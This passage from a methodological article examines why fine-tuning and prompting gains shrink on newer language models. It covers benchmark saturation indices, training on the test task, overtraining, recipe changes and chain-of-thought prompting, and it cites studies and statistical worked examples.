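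### The saturation index

Because the true ceiling is so hard to establish, Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation from the published scores alone. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the *k*th best, *s*ₖ, where *k* is normally five. For a benchmark with *n* questions, they calculate

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)] / *n*^α),

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) / SE,

saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

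*R* is the gap between the two models' scores relative to the gap's estimated noise. If the scores are the same, *R* is zero and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards zero. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. They rated 15 benchmarks high and 14 very high.

The exponent α controls how much the benchmark's size counts. With α = 1, the noise has its usual statistical magnitude. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest from receiving very low values just because of their size.

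This choice can change the verdict completely. Suppose the five best models on a 1,000-question benchmark score between 90% and 92%.

| α | Questions counted | Estimated noise in the gap | *R* | Saturation index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.4 points | 0.05 | 0.998 | very high |
| 0.5 | 32 | 7.2 | 0.28 | 0.93 | very high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.56 | 0.09 | low |

Akhtar and colleagues report a similar sensitivity. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. The ranking was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% of the benchmarks in the same band, again with a rank correlation of 0.92.

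The index is better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether either is saturated. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are highly saturated depends on α = 0.5, a practical compromise rather than an estimate of the real noise.

The bands don't match ordinary significance tests either. In the example with α = 1, the index puts the benchmark in the "low" band, but the gap between the first and fifth models is only 1.56 standard errors, less than the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level in an unpaired test. With α = 1, the gap becomes significant only when the index falls below about 0.02.

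Akhtar and colleagues' formula also uses the best observed score in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so the best model has no headroom by definition. If the five best models scored between 49% and 51% on the same 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.97, higher than for scores around 91%, because scores near 50% are noisier. The index alone therefore cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation below the ceiling.

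On Strozzi's benchmark, the five best results with the procedure range from 81.5% to 98.5%, which gives an index of 0.08, in the "low" band. This doesn't refute his claim that the scores are saturated, because the index is meant for the best models available, and he tested only one commercial model, alongside small models and their fine-tuned versions. But it means his claim rests on a single tie.

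The index compares several models under the same conditions, while a test of shrinkage compares a method's effect on two models. If five leading models all scored between 68% and 70% on 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.97. A new prompt could still raise all five scores by ten points, and the test would show no shrinkage. A method can also lose its effect on a newer model while the leading scores remain far apart.

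Anyone can calculate the index from a public leaderboard, but a shrinkage test needs each model's results with and without the method, preferably task by task. Adding questions to the benchmark makes the shrinkage test more precise without favouring either answer, but it lowers the index whenever the top scores differ and α is above zero.

Estimating headroom requires reading the tasks that the best model fails. There are only three on Strozzi's benchmark. The 4B model has 1.5 points of headroom if all three are sound and none if all three are faulty.

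On a larger benchmark, auditing a random sample of the failures would be enough. Suppose a model scores 95% on 10,000 questions, and an auditor reads 100 of its 500 failures and finds 30 in which the test rejected a correct answer. About 150 questions are then impossible to pass, so the ceiling is roughly 98.5% and the model has 3.5 points of headroom, with a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 3.9 points. The auditor would also have to read a sample of the passes, because lax tests and memorized answers never appear among the failures.

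## Other reasons a gain may shrink on a later model

A significant result would show that the newer model gained less, but not why. A starting score near the ceiling can force a gain to shrink, and a strict scoring rule can make it appear to shrink when it hasn't. Gains also shrink on benchmarks with plenty of room for improvement. The newer model may already have been trained on the task, it may be harder to fine-tune, or the training recipe may have changed along with the model.

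### Practice on the test task

When the intervention is fine-tuning, the shrinkage equals the fall in the newer model's lead over the older one:

D = lead before fine-tuning − lead after fine-tuning.

In the opening example, the newer model led by 16 points before fine-tuning (86% against 70%) and by 12 points afterwards (92% against 80%), so D is 4 points. A large D means that fine-tuning greatly narrowed the newer model's lead, so it helps to ask why that model was ahead before fine-tuning.

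A gain often shrinks because the later model has already practiced the kind of task the benchmark tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of what a benchmark will ask. They don't consider it cheating, because it doesn't require the test questions themselves. For example, the developers of Qwen include instruction data in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining text partly by checking benchmark scores.

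The study compares 56 base models from before and after November 2023, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, adjusting for pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining). The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and compared them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

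| Lead at equal compute, in points | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the newer models' lead, so they gained less than the older models, by roughly 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A ceiling is a poor explanation, because scores after fine-tuning still rose steadily with pretraining compute, and they would have levelled off at the top of the benchmark.

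To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task and left the originals alone (second row of the table). The fine-tuned copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models do, and this lead also disappeared once both groups had trained on the task.

Much of the practice seems to be in answering multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer and older models differed by only about a point when the researchers took the answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the question. When they listed the possible answers and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. Memorizing the questions should have helped the newer models in both formats. A harder multiple-choice benchmark might therefore not restore a lost fine-tuning gain,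 because the same practice would help the newer models there too.

To test whether a later model gains less because it has already had more training on the task, an analyst can give both models the same task-specific training before measuring what the method adds. If the later model's gain is then no longer smaller, the difference came mainly from the older model's lack of such training.

A follow-up supports this kind of comparison. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks. They measured how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 afterward, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Unequal practice would produce this pattern,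 since each model would do unusually well on the tasks it had practised. However, they had dropped six candidate benchmarks for anomalies such as fine-tuning failing to help more than a fifth of the models, so their results provide little evidence about tasks where fine-tuning produces no gains.

Many benchmarks have no suitable training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) instead uses two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first uses a single question with its correct answer to teach the model the format. In the second, the model answers each benchmark question many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one, so this round doesn't use the answer key.

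Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned models beat the base model by 27.07 points on average. The gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel adapted all the models to the test. Some of the change may come from differences in test conditions, because they took the original scores from earlier papers. Overfitting is a less likely explanation, because when they adapted models on half of the questions in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores on the other half were almost the same.

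If a method's gain comes mostly from familiarity with the task, a newer model that is already familiar with the task will gain little, however much headroom it has. Not all gains come from familiarity. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead of the base model after the adaptation.

Strozzi's models also learned from a stronger model's answers, but he didn't run the control that would show what they learned. He suggests training the same base models on 353 general-purpose examples from Opus without written procedures. If the lift turned out the same, the procedures in the training data would not have added to it. He estimates this would take about one day on a single graphics processor for all three model sizes.

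Fine-tuning both models on the same data doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, either. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A dataset that happens to suit the older model could by itself make the gain smaller on the later one. Repeating the comparison with a second dataset would be a sensible precaution.

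### Models that are harder to fine-tune

Developers have trained newer models on more and more text, which can make a model harder to improve by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights whose developers released copies from many stages of pretraining. The later copies were better before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on an instruction-following dataset, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, and overall it fell to the level of copies trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

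Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each copy and averaged three fine-tuning runs, so a badly chosen learning rate or one unlucky run is unlikely to explain their result.

Their explanation is that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. To test this, they pretrained much smaller models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models trained for longer. Past a certain point, the damage grew faster than the models improved, so extra pretraining made the models with added noise worse.

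The effect did not appear in a model with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. Where it appears, it is small compared with the noise on most benchmarks. A 200-task test like Strozzi's would usually miss a two- or three-point difference between gains.

The real cause may be the common practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, rather than the amount of text, as Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. The developers of SmolLM3-3B held the rate constant for a long stretch before reducing it, which makes its effect easier to separate from that of the amount of text. Fine-tuning began to do much more damage to the model's general abilities just where the rate started to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

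*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits their account. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell only moderately often performed as well as or better than the others after fine-tuning, even though they had performed worse before it. Two developers could therefore train models on the same amount of text, yet the models could respond differently to fine-tuning.

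A gain may also shrink because the fine-tuning recipe that suited the older model is too aggressive for the newer one. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models that had learned the new examples equally well, those trained at a lower learning rate had kept more of their general abilities. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage to these abilities by moving gradually from pretraining text to the new examples, or by mixing in some pretraining text throughout.

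An analyst can check for this by trying several learning rates on each model, using separate tasks to choose the best rate, and testing both models on unrelated skills before and after fine-tuning. If the newer model is fragile, its scores on the unrelated skills should fall more than the older model's. There would be no particular reason to expect a larger drop if the newer model had merely been trained on the task already.

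Strozzi ran a small check of this sort and found that the smaller model did worse. He asked 52 general questions, eight of which contained a false premise. In six of those eight cases, the fine-tuned 2B model accepted the premise and invented an answer where its base model would refuse. The fine-tuned 4B model did this in none of them. Strozzi judged the answers by eye and calls the questions a convenience sample, but the results don't suggest that the 4B model was more fragile.

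### Changes of recipe and size

Researchers often adjust the training recipe to suit each model, as Strozzi did, and the adjustment can change the gain by itself.

LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose shared width is the rank. A matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns gets rank × (*d* + *k*) added weights. Strozzi used rank 8 for the 0.8B model, 16 for the 2B model and 32 for the 4B model. Doubling the rank from the 2B to the 4B model therefore doubled the number of added weights, on top of any increase from larger matrices.

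The effect of the 4B model's higher rank is unknown. If the extra capacity helped, it could account for part of that model's larger fine-tuning gain, and a comparison at equal ranks might have shown a decline. Four runs, training both sizes at both ranks, would separate the effect of rank from the effect of size.

His experiments on the 0.8B model suggest that the procedure gain can depend heavily on the recipe. He tried five recipes on that model and considers three of them well-formed.

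| 0.8B model, original scoring | Pass rate with procedure | Procedure gain |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all 353 examples | 58.5% | −5.0 points |
| LoRA, leaving out skills the base model had mastered | 56.5% | −8.0 |
| Retraining the top layers, with procedures removed from the training prompts | 57.0% | +2.5 |

Strozzi concludes that the base model limits the scores with the procedure more than the recipe does, because those scores differ by only two points. But the gains from the procedure range over 10.5 points, three times the shrinkage he tested between the 2B and 4B models. Part of that range is noise, since these are single runs on 200 tasks. A change of recipe between two models could still easily produce a shrinkage of 3.5 points.

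Model size by itself has a large effect on some tasks. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B to choose from a list of options. One of its tests was Banking77, where the model sorts a bank customer's message into one of 77 categories. The paper tried several training mixtures, all of which included examples of sorting messages by intent.

| Banking77 | 0.6B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
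| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 22.2% | 69.0% |
| Gain, intent examples only | 41.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Gain, with reasoning examples added | 37.1 | 4.9 |
| Gain, with reasoning and long documents added | 38.3 | 6.2 |

The gain shrank by more than 30 points with every mixture. The 4B model could gain at most 31 points before reaching 100%, so with intent examples only, at least 10.8 of the 34.1 points of shrinkage were unavoidable. This ceiling doesn't explain the rest, because the 4B model stopped at 76.7%, below the 86.0% that the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored without fine-tuning.

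The gain from training on intent examples shrinks on every measurement scale, unlike Strozzi's procedure gain. The training removed 54% of the 0.6B model's failures but only 25% of the 4B model's, and it raised their log-odds of success by 1.83 and 0.39, respectively.

Li and Wagle think that fine-tuning taught the small model basic skills that the 4B model already had, such as keeping to the required format. If so, the apparent effect of size is partly an effect of practice. The pattern also doesn't always hold. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the mixture with long documents raised the 4B model's score by 4.0 points and left the 0.6B model's unchanged.

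The two models also come from different releases, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so comparing them can't show how much of the shrinkage is due to size. Measuring that would require a small and a large model from each release, all four trained with the same recipe.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can determine whether a model gains at all. On JevBench, a set of 231 decision tasks, full fine-tuning lowered the 4B model's score from 81.4% to 80.1%, while LoRA raised it to 84.0%, a difference of nine tasks between the two fine-tuned versions.

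### Small gains with ample headroom

The 4B model got more than half of MMLU-Pro wrong before fine-tuning, scoring 47.1%. All three mixtures in the table lowered its score by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The 0.6B model started at 22.2%, and its score also fell.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a way to understand such results in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores on six benchmarks for several thousand models that had been trained further after pretraining. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute don't exceed. This boundary is less sensitive to outliers than the highest score.

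They then checked whether the boundary held for later models by fitting it to models from one period and testing it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, too many new models were above it because training methods for mathematics kept improving.

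A second analysis estimated the attainable score by size and date instead of by compute.

| Attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Training may add far less to a particular model than its headroom suggests. Suppose a model with 13 billion weights scores 50% on both MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro, and both have a ceiling near 100%, leaving about 50 points of headroom on each. The best models of its size are 44 points ahead on MATH Level 5, so a good training method could raise its score a lot. They are only two points ahead on MMLU-Pro, so almost any method will look as if it has stopped working there.

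The difference probably arises because MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge, which models acquire mainly in pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. Li and Wagle likewise conclude from their own flat results that fine-tuning can't supply knowledge the base model lacks.

A developer who sees a gain shrink can therefore compare each model's starting score with the best scores from models of similar size or compute. If the newer model started close to those scores and the older one didn't, a smaller gain is expected, and the benchmark may still be useful for larger models. The best scores only reflect what developers have achieved so far, and the rise from 3% to 94% in mathematics is a good reason not to treat them as a fixed limit.

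### Smaller gains from "think step by step"

Prompting methods can lose their effect in a similar way. In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the once standard advice to tell a model to "think step by step". They gave eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science test, and asked each question 25 times under each prompt. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't tell them to.

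| Average gain over a prompt asking for an immediate answer | Reasoning model? | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | 3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

The instruction also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer, which Meincke and colleagues consider a poor trade for such small gains.

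The gain probably shrinks because developers have built the method into the later model, which resembles practice on the test task. Many of the older models also reason briefly by default, but the baseline prompt told them to answer without any explanation or thinking. Part of their apparent gain therefore comes from the baseline prompt lowering their scores.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. When a model had to answer a question correctly in all 25 attempts to get credit, the instruction to reason step by step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1 points but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2. The reasoning helped with hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on easy ones.

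The published comparisons are between prompts within each model. They don't test whether one model's gain is smaller than another's, although the word "decreasing" in the title implies that comparison. By a rough calculation for the clearest pair, luck in the choice of questions is a very poor explanation for the drop. The gain fell by 16.8 points from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would fail a two-sided test at the 5% level only if the standard error of D were above 8.6 points. If the two gains are independent, each model's gain would then need a standard deviation of about 85 points across the 198 questions. The maximum possible is about 100, which would mean that the instruction turned nearly every question from always wrong to always right, or the reverse.

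The fine-tuning gains of GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini differ by 1.3 points. Even if each gain had a standard deviation of only 30 points across questions, a one-sided test would need about 6,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.
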